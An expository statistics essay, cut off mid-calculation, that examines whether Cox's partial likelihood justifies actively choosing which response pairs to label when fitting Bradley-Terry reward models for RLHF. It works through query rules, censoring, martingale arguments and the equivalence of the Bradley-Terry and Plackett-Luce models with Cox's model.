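# Does Cox partial likelihood justify actively choosing which response pairs to label for reward models?

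## Reward models, pairwise labels and the argument to be tested

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that assigns a number, the reward, to a response y to a prompt x. Developers fit it to human preferences so that the responses people prefer get higher rewards. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage in which a language model learns to produce high-reward responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the standard pipeline, in which developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that humans wrote, then train the reward model on comparisons between responses, then optimise the language model against that reward.

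The data are comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two responses they prefer than to write an ideal one. A label records which response a person preferred. Labels cost money, and Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that each one may need an expert in a field like medicine. Many methods therefore use the labels they already have to choose which pair to label next, rather than choosing pairs at random. This is called active learning.

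This raises the question of whether the fit is still valid when earlier labels determine which pairs are labelled next. One possible defence comes from survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as death or relapse. David Cox used its central tool, the partial likelihood, in 1972 and formalised it in 1975, as Reid recounts in *On Partial Likelihood*. The partial likelihood remains valid when the set of people under observation depends on past events. Its formula closely resembles the one for reward models, but that resemblance alone does not show that the same validity applies to them.

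### From labels to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns two rewards into a probability:

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring response 1 equal its reward minus the reward of response 2. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

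Fitting a reward model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. In practice developers minimise the log-loss, which for one label is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the winning response and r_l that of the losing one. Suppose the current rewards put response 1 ahead by 2. The loss is 0.13 if the person prefers response 1 and 2.13 if they prefer response 2, so the fit changes mostly in response to labels that contradict it.

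In the simplest case, the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the prompt and response and θ is a list of weights. The features are usually the internal representation that a language model computes for the prompt and response (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, in the survey by Liu and colleagues). Then r₁ − r₂ = θ·d, where d is the difference between the two feature lists, and estimating θ is an ordinary logistic regression of the label on d. Large reward models are not linear in fixed features, because developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train all the layers together. But the last layer is still linear in the features it receives, and much of the theory of active querying concerns that layer.

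Write y = 1 if the person prefers response 1 and y = 0 otherwise, and p for the Bradley-Terry probability. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is then, for one label,

(y − p)d.

Statisticians call this derivative the score. It equals the surprise in the label times the feature difference. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ at which the scores of all the labels sum to zero.

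These formulas depend only on differences between rewards, so only differences can be learned. Adding 10 to every reward, for example, changes no probability. If each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt changes no probability. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) compare whole AI models on a given prompt and remove this ambiguity by fixing one model's value at zero. Doubling every reward does change the probabilities, so the data can determine how far apart the rewards of two responses are.

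### Choosing the next pair

Each round of active querying starts by fitting the reward model to the labels collected so far. The query rule, which is the procedure that picks the pairs to label, then uses the model to rate a pool of unlabelled pairs by some formula and selects the highest-rated ones. People label these pairs, and the model is refitted with their answers added to the data. In the experiments in *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), each round begins with 500 randomly drawn prompts. Ten responses per prompt make 45 possible pairs, so there are 22,500 candidates within prompts. The formula then selects between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 candidates, and the whole reward model is retrained before the next round.

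The case for picking at all rests on Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine the parameters. For one pair it is the variance of the score:

p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

The matrix ddᵀ records the direction in which the two responses differ, and p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. This variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. For the same feature difference, a little over five labels on a pair with p = 0.95 therefore provide as much information as one label on a pair with p = 0.5. Shen and colleagues compare the more predictable case to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result provides little information about either player.

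A good pair needs both an uncertain outcome and a real difference between the responses, so even pairs are not always best. With a single feature and a non-zero weight, a pair at exactly p = 0.5 has no feature difference, and its label provides no information. The information in this case is d²p(1 − p), where d is the feature difference, and it peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, or p ≈ 0.92. Query rules differ largely in how they balance uncertainty against the difference between responses.

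Predictive entropy looks only at the outcome. With p̂ for the probability under the current fit, the rule picks the pair with the largest value of

−p̂ log p̂ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂),

which means the pair with p̂ closest to 0.5. The largest-gap rule does the reverse and picks the pair with the greatest |r̂₁ − r̂₂|. By the information formula that looks perverse, but it steers labels towards responses with extreme rewards, and the eventual purpose of a reward model is often to find the best response. D-optimality comes from the classical theory of experimental design. It picks the batch of pairs that maximises

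det( Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ ),

the determinant of the Fisher information. A larger determinant means a smaller volume for the region of plausible θ. The past-aware version adds the information from earlier labels inside the determinant, which discourages asking again about directions that those labels have already settled.

Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* derive a short form of the past-aware criterion for a single extra pair, which raises the log-determinant by log(1 + p̂(1 − p̂) dᵀVd), where V is the inverse of the information so far. A toy case with two features shows how much the rules can differ. The fitted weights are (0, 1), and the labels so far provide 4 units of information about the first weight and 1 about the second.

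| Pair | Feature difference d | Predicted gap | p̂ | Entropy | Rise in log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.061 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.582 | 0.179 |
| C | (0, 6) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.017 | 0.085 |

Entropy selects pair A, the largest gap selects C, and D-optimality selects B, because B's outcome is fairly uncertain and helps estimate the weight that is known less precisely.

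Zhao and Jun object that D-optimality accounts for the width of the range of plausible values for a gap, but not for where that range lies. A range from 2 to 6 makes the winner clear, even though it is much wider than a range from −0.1 to 0.3, which leaves the winner uncertain. Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair's gap by the size of the gap, and allocates labels to reduce the largest ratio.

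All these rules need p̂ or an estimated gap, which come from earlier labels, so the choice of pairs depends on those labels. One exception, which Shen and colleagues test, maximises the determinant of Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ. This contains no probabilities, so with fixed features an experimenter could choose every pair before collecting any labels. But when the features come from the last layer of a network that the experimenter retrains each round, they depend on past labels too.

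### The trouble with a chosen sample

Pairs picked this way are not a random sample of the pairs on which people will use the reward model. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) describes this problem for machine learning in general. Training minimises the average loss on the labelled data, which estimates the average loss over the whole population if the data are a random sample, but not if they are actively chosen. For example, if the current reward model has an expected loss of 0.10 on 90 easy pairs and 0.69 on 10 hard ones, the average over all 100 pairs is about 0.16. If an entropy rule selects only the 10 hard pairs for labelling, the expected average loss on the labelled data is 0.69.

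Farquhar and colleagues correct the average by giving more weight to points the rule was unlikely to pick. This requires every point in the pool to have some chance of selection, so a rule that always picks the top-rated pair must first be made partly random. They found that the correction improved estimates in linear regression but could be useless or even harmful with deep neural networks, where the bias had been helping to limit overfitting.

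The average loss can be biased without biasing the rewards. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the same θ governs easy and hard pairs, so labels on hard pairs are valid evidence about it. The risk of biased rewards is greater when something is wrong with the model or the labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers the case where a language model supplies the labels instead of people. The judge's errors may cancel out over a reference distribution of comparisons, and so have no net effect on the rewards, but not cancel out over the comparisons that an active rule selects.

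Market researchers had a version of this dispute two decades ago. In conjoint analysis, they infer how much people value a product's features from their answers about alternative products, and adaptive questionnaires choose each question based on the previous answers. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) gives an example of the bias that can result from adaptive "utility balance", the practice of offering alternatives that look about equally attractive so far. This practice is similar to the entropy rule. Economists call the problem endogeneity, a correlation between the explanatory variables and the errors. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues) explains that one would expect it here because what a person sees in one question depends on their earlier choices.

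By contrast, *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* accepts that sampling experiments had shown a bias, but still concludes that endogeneity is "ignorable for estimation" once the data have been collected. It relies on the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the information the data provide about the parameters. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because sampling experiments measure how estimates behave over many repetitions, while the likelihood principle concerns a single existing data set.

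### The argument

The defence from survival analysis has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Partial likelihood stays valid when selection depends on the past.
2. The Bradley-Terry likelihood has the form of a partial likelihood.
3. Query rules use only the past.
4. Therefore, choosing pairs actively does no harm.

Nagpal (2025) states the second premise clearly in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*. Nagpal compares Cox's partial likelihood with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings, and finds the same product of ratios in both. Nagpal concludes that reward models inherit an assumption of Cox's and will probably misjudge preferences where it fails, for instance on polarising topics. The paper doesn't discuss how to choose which pairs to label.

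For the third premise, Roy and colleagues give an explicit definition. Their query rule is a sequence of probability distributions over pairs, and each distribution may depend on the current prompt and on all earlier prompts, pairs and labels, but not on the label of the pair being chosen.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) do not appeal to partial likelihood either, although the argument would suit their method. They use the textbook result that estimates in generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, are approximately normal in large samples, with the inverse of the Fisher information as their covariance. The abstract of *Active Reward Modeling*, the version of their paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, credits classical experimental design. But they describe the information as a sum over independent data points, and pairs chosen in light of earlier labels are not independent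 of those labels. An argument from partial likelihood, if it worked, would help to fill that gap.

How much it would fill depends on what "no harm" means, and there are at least four candidates.

The weakest claim is about which formula to use. The probabilities with which the query rule picked the pairs drop out of the likelihood for θ, so the analyst can minimise the same log-loss as with random pairs and needn't model the selection.

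The score also has mean zero at the true θ, meaning that the expected value of the next (y − p)d is zero given everything that has happened so far. So no label systematically shifts the fit in one direction, whichever pair the rule picks.

Most people want reward estimates that are right on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, or that at least approach the right values as labels accumulate. Estimates can be biased even when the likelihood does not depend on the rule for choosing pairs. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) illustrates this with a method that educational assessors use to rank pupils' work by pairwise comparison. Given the same set of preferences, the estimate is the same whether the pairing was random or adaptive. But adaptive pairing leads to greater bias because it more often produces data sets that yield extreme estimates.

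The most demanding meaning is correct coverage, which requires a 95% confidence interval for a reward difference to contain the true difference in 95% of repetitions. Zhao and Jun describe a learner who picks each pair using all the data so far, but the interval they quote comes from a theorem for a fixed design, in which each label depends on its own pair and, given that pair, is independent of the other labels. Adaptive choice breaks this condition. If the rule selects pair B after one answer and pair C after the other, the first label can be inferred from which pair came second. Zhao and Jun say that their framework doesn't depend on this interval, so a different theorem could replace it, but that theorem would have to allow for the dependence between labels. Liu and colleagues also require guarantees for reward models to hold when the preference model itself is wrong.

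## What Cox's partial likelihood protects against

The argument's first premise is that partial likelihood stays valid when selection depends on the past. In a survival study, selection is patients entering and leaving observation. The premise holds for only some reasons for leaving, and the derivation of the formula shows which ones.

### Hazards and censoring

A patient's hazard at time t is the rate at which the event happens among patients who have reached t without it. If the event is death, a hazard of 0.02 per week means that a patient alive on Monday has about a 2% chance of dying by the next Monday.

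Few studies observe every event, because some patients move away or withdraw and others are still well when the study closes. For these patients, the researcher knows only that the event had not happened by the last observation, and statisticians call their recorded times censored. *Regression Models and Life-Tables* (Cox, 1972) uses the remission times of 42 leukaemia patients, where the event is relapse. All 21 patients in the control group relapsed under observation, but 12 of the 21 on the drug 6-MP had censored times. Leaving out those 12 would make the drug look worse than it was, because they include the four longest remissions in the study.

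Cox's model makes use of the censored patients for as long as they remain in view. It gives patient i the hazard

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) exp(β'zᵢ),

where zᵢ is a list of covariates such as treatment and age, β is a list of unknown weights, and λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all patients share. The baseline can have any shape. It may be high just after surgery, fall for a year and then rise with age. With fixed covariates, the ratio of two patients' hazards is exp(β'(zᵢ − zⱼ)) at all times, which is why the model has the name "proportional hazards". Real hazards need not oblige, for example when a drug works only while patients are taking it.

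### How the baseline cancels

Suppose that one patient dies at time t. The risk set R contains everyone who was under observation just before t and so could have been the one to die. During a very short interval dt, patient i dies with probability λ₀(t) exp(β'zᵢ) dt, and two deaths are so unlikely that they can be ignored. The probability that somebody in R dies is the sum of these terms. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that the death is patient i's:

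λ₀(t) exp(β'zᵢ) dt / Σⱼ λ₀(t) exp(β'zⱼ) dt = exp(β'zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β'zⱼ),

with both sums over the risk set. The baseline hazard and dt appear in every term above and below the line, so they cancel. The partial likelihood is the product of these factors, one for each death.

In the leukaemia data, one patient on the drug relapsed in week 7. By then, three relapses and one censoring in week 6 had reduced the drug group from 21 patients to 17, and nine relapses had reduced the control group to 12. If control patients have e^β times the hazard of treated ones, the week 7 relapse contributes the factor 1/(17 + 12e^β) to the partial likelihood. The patient censored in week 6 counts in the denominators up to that week and in none afterwards. Using all the relapses, Cox estimated β = 1.65, which makes the hazard about five times as high without the drug.

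The factors in Cox's partial likelihood leave out the lengths of time between events. Cox reasoned that if the baseline can have any shape, it could be zero throughout a period without events, so such a period gives no information about β. Leaving out these lengths lost little precision in his example. His 95% limits for β were 0.78 and 2.60, compared with 0.83 and 2.43 from an analysis that assumed a constant baseline.

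### Splitting the likelihood in two

Cox gave the method its general form in 1975. As Reid presents it, the data arrive in a sequence X₁, S₁, X₂, S₂, and so on up to Xₙ, Sₙ. Any joint probability is a product of the probability of each item given the items before it, and here the product splits into two:

∏ f(xⱼ | everything before xⱼ) × ∏ f(sⱼ | everything before sⱼ).

The partial likelihood is the second product. In a survival study, Sⱼ is the identity of the patient who dies at the j-th death. Xⱼ covers everything else since the previous death, including who withdrew, who joined, and when the j-th death occurred. The analyst keeps the probabilities of who died and discards those of when deaths occurred and who left.

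Cox gave two aims for choosing the split. The discarded factors should not contain important information about the parameters of interest, and the kept factors should be as free of nuisance parameters as possible. Nuisance parameters are unknowns in the model, such as the baseline hazard, that the analyst doesn't want to estimate. The cancellation meets the second aim exactly, but whether a split meets the first depends on the problem.

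*Examples Questioning the Use of Partial Likelihood* (Pereira and Lindley, 1987) gives a case in which partial likelihood fails badly. A measurement t has mean μ and a variance close to 1 that depends slightly on a nuisance parameter. Given t, a second measurement a has mean t + μ and variance 1. Partial likelihood uses only the second distribution, which is free of the nuisance parameter, and estimates μ by a − t, with variance 1. But a/2 also estimates μ, with a variance of only about one half. Partial likelihood therefore discards half of the information, although its estimate is still centred on μ.

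The protection against selection comes from the conditioning, not from the two desiderata, which concern only precision and convenience. Withdrawals are among the X's, and each kept factor conditions on the earlier X's. The analyst therefore needs no model of why patients left, as long as the probabilities of who dies next remain correct after the withdrawals. This holds even if the doctors know β from an earlier trial and use it to guide withdrawals. The analyst would then miss the information about β in the doctors' decisions, but the kept factors would be as correct as before.

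### The dispute over the name

In 1972 Cox called his product a conditional likelihood. That term normally means the probability of the data given the value of some statistic, and several discussants of his paper could not see what the statistic was. John Kalbfleisch and Ross Prentice considered three patients who die at times t₁, t₂ and t₃. The first factor conditions on a death at t₁ with all three patients at risk. The second conditions on a death at t₂ with patient 1 already dead, which includes the outcome whose probability the first factor describes. The factors therefore do not all condition on the same event. Treating them as independent experiments instead would allow the same patient to die more than once.

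Conditioning on the full set of death times does not rescue the name, because it brings the baseline back. Take two patients with relative hazards 2 and 1. Cox's factor for the first patient dying first is 2/3. Once both death times are known, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−G)),

where G is the baseline hazard accumulated between the two deaths. It is 0.73 for G = 1 and 0.52 for G = 0.1. A long gap suggests that the survivor was the patient with the lower hazard, so the time of the second death is evidence about who died first. Cox's factors leave that evidence out, because they condition only on what had happened by the time of each death.

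In his reply, Cox conceded that the paper had been "unduly cryptic" and explained that each probability was conditional on what happened at earlier time points and on any censoring in between. The name "partial likelihood" followed in 1975, though according to Reid, Cox kept grumbling that it had really been a form of conditional likelihood.

The dispute matters because the standard large-sample theory for conditional likelihoods does not automatically cover a product of this kind. The same formula can be derived in other ways. Without censoring, and with covariates that stay fixed, it is the probability of the order in which the patients die. It is also, up to a constant, what remains of the full likelihood after maximising over the baseline hazard. But Waagepetersen (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Cox's proportional hazards model and Cox's partial likelihood* that it is not crucial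 to regard the formula as a likelihood, since it is enough to study how its derivative behaves.

### A withdrawal that does no harm, and one that does

Four patients have relative hazards θ, 1, θ and 1, where θ is now a single unknown hazard ratio. Patient 1 dies first. All four were at risk, so the factor is

θ / (θ + 1 + θ + 1) = θ / (2θ + 2).

A doctor who saw this death withdraws patient 2 from the study. Patient 3 dies next. Only patients 3 and 4 were still at risk, and the factor is

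θ / (θ + 1).

If patient 2 had stayed, the probability that patient 3 dies next would have been θ/(θ + 2). For θ = 2, the withdrawal raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and each number is correct for its own risk set. The doctor's decision depended on the first death but did not change the hazards of patients 3 and 4, so the new ratio is the correct probability that patient 3 dies before patient 4. The analyst only has to compute the denominator from the patients who were still at risk.

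The product of the two factors is θ²/(2(θ + 1)²), which keeps rising as θ grows. Although both factors are correct, two deaths are too little data here to give a finite estimate of θ.

Now suppose the doctor can sometimes tell from a private sign that a patient is about to die. Patients 3 and 4 are at risk, and the true θ is 2, so patient 3's hazard is twice patient 4's. The doctor notices the sign before half of the deaths that patient 3 would suffer, and withdraws the patient before the death can be recorded. Over many repetitions, patient 3 would have been the first to die in two thirds of cases, but half of those deaths are missing from the records. Patient 3's death is therefore recorded with both at risk in one third of cases, and patient 4's in another third. The recorded deaths split evenly, so a fit to them gives θ = 1, which means no difference in hazard.

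The formula is the same in both stories, and both records show that a patient left the study, but the departures give different information. Patient 2 left because another patient had died, which told us nothing about patient 2's own prospects beyond what the covariates and earlier events already did. Statisticians call such censoring independent, even though it depends on earlier outcomes. Censoring is informative when, as with the private sign, it tells us something more about when the departing patient would have died.

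Censoring may also depend on the covariates in the model. Cox thought it unsatisfactory to assume otherwise, since one treatment group can have far more censored patients than another, as happened in his leukaemia data. He did assume throughout that the only information about a censored patient's event time is that it lies beyond the censoring time. He called this assumption "rather strong" and noted that testing it requires suitable supplementary information. In the discussion, P. W. Glassborow preferred the older word "withdrawal" to "censoring", because it is a reminder that withdrawal is itself a type of failure and often not independent of the other types. Cox agreed that the assumption was important.

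Informative censoring distorts θ when it removes imminent deaths at different rates for patients with different covariates. If the doctor instead spotted half of all imminent deaths, regardless of the patient, and withdrew those patients, every recorded hazard would be half of the true one. The factor of one half would cancel just as the baseline does, and the recorded deaths would still be in the ratio 2 to 1.

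### Predictability and the score

*Cox's regression model for counting processes* (Andersen and Gill, 1981; journal version 1982) gives the general account of why withdrawal that depends on the past is harmless. *Understanding Cox's Regression Model* (Gill, 1984) explains the same ideas informally.

For each patient, let Nᵢ(t) count the events up to time t, and let Yᵢ(t) be 1 if the patient is under observation just before t and 0 otherwise. Given everything that happened before t, the probability of an event for patient i in the next short interval is

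Yᵢ(t) λ₀(t) exp(β'Zᵢ(t)) dt,

where Zᵢ(t) is the patient's current list of covariates. For this to make sense, both Yᵢ(t) and Zᵢ(t) must be predictable, meaning that they are fixed once everything earlier is known. They may still be random when the study begins. Patients can join late or return after researchers had lost touch with them. A doctor can cut a treatment short because of side effects, and the model can include the treatment status as a covariate, provided that its value at t describes the patient just before t.

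The running total of actual minus expected events, computed interval by interval, is a martingale, meaning that its next increment has mean zero given the past. Multiplying each increment by something predictable keeps the mean at zero, because a quantity already fixed by the past cannot be correlated with the next increment. This step allows selection to depend on earlier outcomes.

The score for β has exactly this structure. Each death contributes

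(covariates of the patient who died) − (weighted average of the covariates in the risk set),

where each patient's weight is proportional to exp(β'z). The weighted average is what one expects the dead patient's covariates to be, given the risk set. At the true β, the difference therefore has mean zero given the past.

We can check this with the four patients. Let z be 1 for patients 1 and 3 and 0 for patients 2 and 4, so that θ = e^β, and set θ = 2. The table gives the score from the second death under three policies. In the last row, as before, the doctor withdraws patient 3 first in half of the cases where that patient would die, and the figures cover deaths recorded while both patients were at risk.

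| Policy before the second death | Probability that patient 3 is the one recorded | Score if patient 3 dies | Score if another patient dies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 2 stays | 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Doctor withdraws patient 2 after the first death | 2/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Doctor acts on a private sign about patient 3 | 1/2 | +1/3 | −2/3 | −1/6 |

Withdrawing patient 2 changes the size of the score's possible steps but not their mean. Acting on the private sign gives the score a steady downward bias, which more data will not remove.

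The last row also shows that predictability alone is not enough. The doctor saw the sign before the death, so the withdrawal was predictable from the doctor's history. But given that history, patient 3's hazard rises sharply when the sign appears, and the model's hazard is wrong. Given only the study's records, the hazard of a recorded death is half of what the model assigns. In both cases the expected number of events is wrong, and the increments no longer have mean zero. The history has to contain whatever influenced who stayed, and the model has to give the right relative hazards given that history. Gill's definition of the past allows for this, since it includes other events in the model besides the deaths.

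Similarly, this partial likelihood cannot in general use covariates measured at the random times of failure, as Self and Prentice (1982) note in *Commentary on Andersen and Gill's "Cox's Regression Model for Counting Processes"*. For instance, a blood-pressure reading from the moment of death may reflect the death itself.

### From a mean-zero score to a normal estimate

The score has mean zero in any study that meets these conditions, whatever its size. Confidence intervals also require the estimate to be approximately normal around the true β.

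For large samples, the error in the estimate is roughly the score at the true β divided by the information. In a textbook sample of independent patients, the score is a sum of independent terms, so the ordinary central limit theorem makes it approximately normal. In Cox's model, the terms depend on one another through the risk sets because, as Cox noted in 1972, the outcomes at earlier deaths influence the population at risk later. Andersen and Gill therefore used a central limit theorem for martingales, which has two main requirements. First, the individual jumps in the score must become negligible compared with the total, so that no single death dominates. Second, the accumulated conditional variance, divided by the sample size, must converge to a fixed value. This variance is the sum of the variances of the score's increments, each conditional on its own past.

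A study can fail the second requirement while its score keeps mean zero. Imagine a very large trial with two equal groups and a true β of 0. If the first death is in the control group, the doctors change nothing. If it is in the treatment group, they withdraw most of that group, so that it makes up a tenth of those at risk from then on. This rule uses only past events. Each death contributes a variance of A(1 − A), where A is the treatment group's share of the risk set, so the contribution is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.09 in the second. After n deaths the accumulated variance is about 0.25n or 0.09n, depending on which group had the first death. Over many repetitions of the trial, the scaled score follows a mixture of two normal distributions with different variances, which is not normal. Dividing each score by the square root of its own accumulated variance fixes this example, because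 the first death alone determines which variance applies. The fix can fail when later outcomes keep changing the variance.

Andersen and Gill's conditions rule such cases out. The accumulated baseline hazard must be finite over the study period, and weighted averages of the covariates over the risk set must converge to fixed functions of time. No patient with extreme covariates can have too much influence. The limiting information matrix must also be positive definite, so that the data contain information about every combination of the coefficients. Under these conditions, the estimate converges to the true β, and its error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the limiting information matrix. Gill says more plainly that the sample has to be large enough for the averages over the risk set to be almost non-random.

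The usual standard errors are also valid under these conditions. Reid compares partial likelihood with other likelihoods assembled from convenient pieces, most of which need a variance correction called the "sandwich formula". Partial likelihood doesn't need this correction. Waagepetersen shows that its score terms are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero given the earlier ones, so their variances add up. Each term's conditional variance also equals its contribution to the information, so the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak estimates the variance of the total score. Cox used this observed curvature from the start. To compute the expected curvature, he would have needed to know when the patients who relapsed would otherwise have left the study, which is rarely known.

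All of this applies beyond hazards. *Theory of Partial Likelihood* (Wong, 1986) develops a general asymptotic theory for estimates that maximise any partial likelihood. It gives conditions for consistency (convergence to the true value) and asymptotic normality, and a way to calculate how much efficiency is lost by discarding the other factors. Its special cases include Cox regression and time series with missing segments, which have no patients or risk sets. Anyone who wants to use the idea outside survival analysis can therefore write their own data as a sequence of X's and S's and check Wong's conditions directly, rather than rely on a resemblance to Cox's formula.

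### The exact protection

Suppose the analyst knows the risk set at each death, everything that influenced who was in it happened before that death, and the model gives the correct relative hazards of its members given all those influences. Then each factor of the partial likelihood is a correct conditional probability, and the score has mean zero at the true β, whatever rule decided who stayed under observation. The rule may use earlier deaths, earlier withdrawals, covariates in the model, or interim estimates of β computed from these, and the analyst doesn't need to know it.

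The protection does not cover a rule that uses extra information about who is about to die, unless the effect is the same for everyone at risk and cancels. It also does not make the estimate of β unbiased in a finite study. Convergence to the true value, approximate normality and correct large-sample coverage require the further conditions on the size of the increments, the accumulated variance and the information. A rule that uses only past data can still violate those conditions.

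## The Bradley-Terry model as a Cox model with two at risk

The argument's second premise, that the Bradley-Terry likelihood has the form of a partial likelihood, is correct. *On a connection between the Bradley-Terry model and the Cox proportional hazards model* (Su and Zhou, 2006) showed that the two likelihoods coincide when each comparison has its own baseline hazard. The derivation treats each comparison as a race between two responses.

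### The race

Response 1 has an event time T₁ with hazard λ₀(t)exp(r₁), and response 2 has an independent event time T₂ with hazard λ₀(t)exp(r₂). The response whose event comes first wins. In a medical study the event is usually a bad outcome, but the algebra is the same.

The baseline can go at once. Measure time by the baseline hazard accumulated so far instead of by the calendar. This speeds up or slows down both responses alike, so it cannot change which comes first, as Slud (2005), in *Handout on Marginal and Partial Likelihood*, notes for Cox's model in general. On the new clock the hazards are the constants a = exp(r₁) and b = exp(r₂). The probability that neither event has happened by time u is exp(−(a + b)u), and response 1 then has its event in the next short interval with probability a du. Adding up over all u gives

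P(T₁ < T₂) = ∫₀^∞ a exp(−(a + b)u) du = a/(a + b) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

With rewards of 1 and 0, the rates are 2.72 and 1, and response 1 wins 2.72/3.72 = 73% of races. This share is the same for short and long races because the ratio of the two rates is constant over time.

### Matching the terms

| Cox model | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Risk set | The two responses in the pair |
| Patient who has the event | Preferred response |
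| Relative hazard exp(β'z) | exp(r(x, y)) |
| Stratum | Prompt |
| Baseline hazard of the stratum | Anything that raises or lowers all rewards for that prompt |

A stratum is a group of patients, such as those at one hospital, with its own baseline hazard. The analyst compares patients only within their stratum and multiplies the strata's partial likelihoods. For the last row of the table, we can write the reward as r(x, y) = c(x) + u(x, y), where c(x) is the same for every response to prompt x. The hazard is then λ₀(t)exp(c(x)) × exp(u(x, y)). The first factor, λ₀(t)exp(c(x)), is the prompt's baseline hazard and cancels from the partial likelihood.

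If people label several pairs for one prompt, each label needs a new set of event times, and so its own stratum. Otherwise a response that had won once would leave the risk set, like a patient who had died, and could not be compared again.

The cancellation also requires both responses to answer the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues for comparing responses across prompts as well. In those comparisons c(x₁) − c(x₂) stays in the log-odds, so the shift has to be estimated. If two responses have equal u but their prompts' shifts differ by 2, their win probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

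### The same formula in economics

Economists reached this formula without hazards. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper from the year of Cox's article that came out in print in 1974, set out what is now the standard model of choice among a few options. In a conditional logit, a person chooses option j from a given set with probability

exp(vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ),

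where vⱼ is the option's score. This is Cox's factor with the set of options as the risk set, and with two options it is the Bradley-Terry model.

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to two psychologists. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose the option with the highest score after random noise, which he assumed was normal. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the ratio formula from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block connected the two approaches by proving that some distribution of noise leads to Luce's formula. McFadden then showed that independent and identically distributed noise terms lead to this formula only if their distribution function is exp(−e^(−y)), now usually called the Gumbel distribution.

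If a response with reward r has an event time T with constant hazard exp(r), then −log T equals r plus Gumbel noise, so the first response to have its event is also the one with the higher noisy reward. In Sun and colleagues' account of reward modelling, the noise is the annotator's bias. Each annotator compares the true rewards plus personal biases, and the preference looks random because the annotator is drawn at random from a population.

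Luce's axiom can give implausible probabilities when two options are nearly identical. McFadden considers people who are indifferent on average between a pony and a bicycle, and are then offered a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. One would expect half of them to take the pony and a quarter to take each bicycle, but the formula gives each of the three options a third. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) proposed a model with normal noise that avoids this restriction by allowing for correlation. Reward models fitted to pairs avoid the problem because there is no third option to distort the choice, but it can return when people rank several responses and two of them are nearly identical.

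### Ranked lists

Suppose a person ranks three responses to one prompt in the order A, B, C, and their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The race simply continues after the first event. A comes first with probability

e / (e + 1 + e⁻¹) = 0.665.

B and C are still at risk. Their hazards are constant, so the elapsed time makes no difference, and B comes next with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. C is then last, so the ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

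This is the Plackett-Luce model, and with one ranking per prompt its likelihood is a Cox partial likelihood stratified by prompt. Statisticians use the equivalence in both directions. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) credit Allison and Christakis with showing in 1994 that ordinary Cox software can fit rankings, though it can be slow. On 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, a package built on Cox regression took 11 seconds and their own took 1.4 seconds. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood*, Ohigashi, Orihara and Sugasawa (2026) fit survival data with methods for rankings.

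Lists can also be censored. If the person names A as the best response and stops, B and C are like patients still alive at the end of a study. They count in the denominator, and the likelihood is just the first factor, 0.665. If the person puts A and B above C without ordering A and B, the likelihood is the sum over the two possible orders, 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, uses the exponential race to compute such sums without listing every order.

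If the worst response goes first instead, with rates exp(−r), a pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this derivation to Holman and Marley. For longer lists, the direction changes the probabilities. When responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and 0, the ranking A, B, C from best to worst has probability 0.393 if the best goes first and 0.412 if the worst does.

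### Pairs taken from a ranking

An analyst can instead break the ranking into A over B, A over C and B over C, and fit the Bradley-Terry model as if these were three separate labels. The product is then

0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471,

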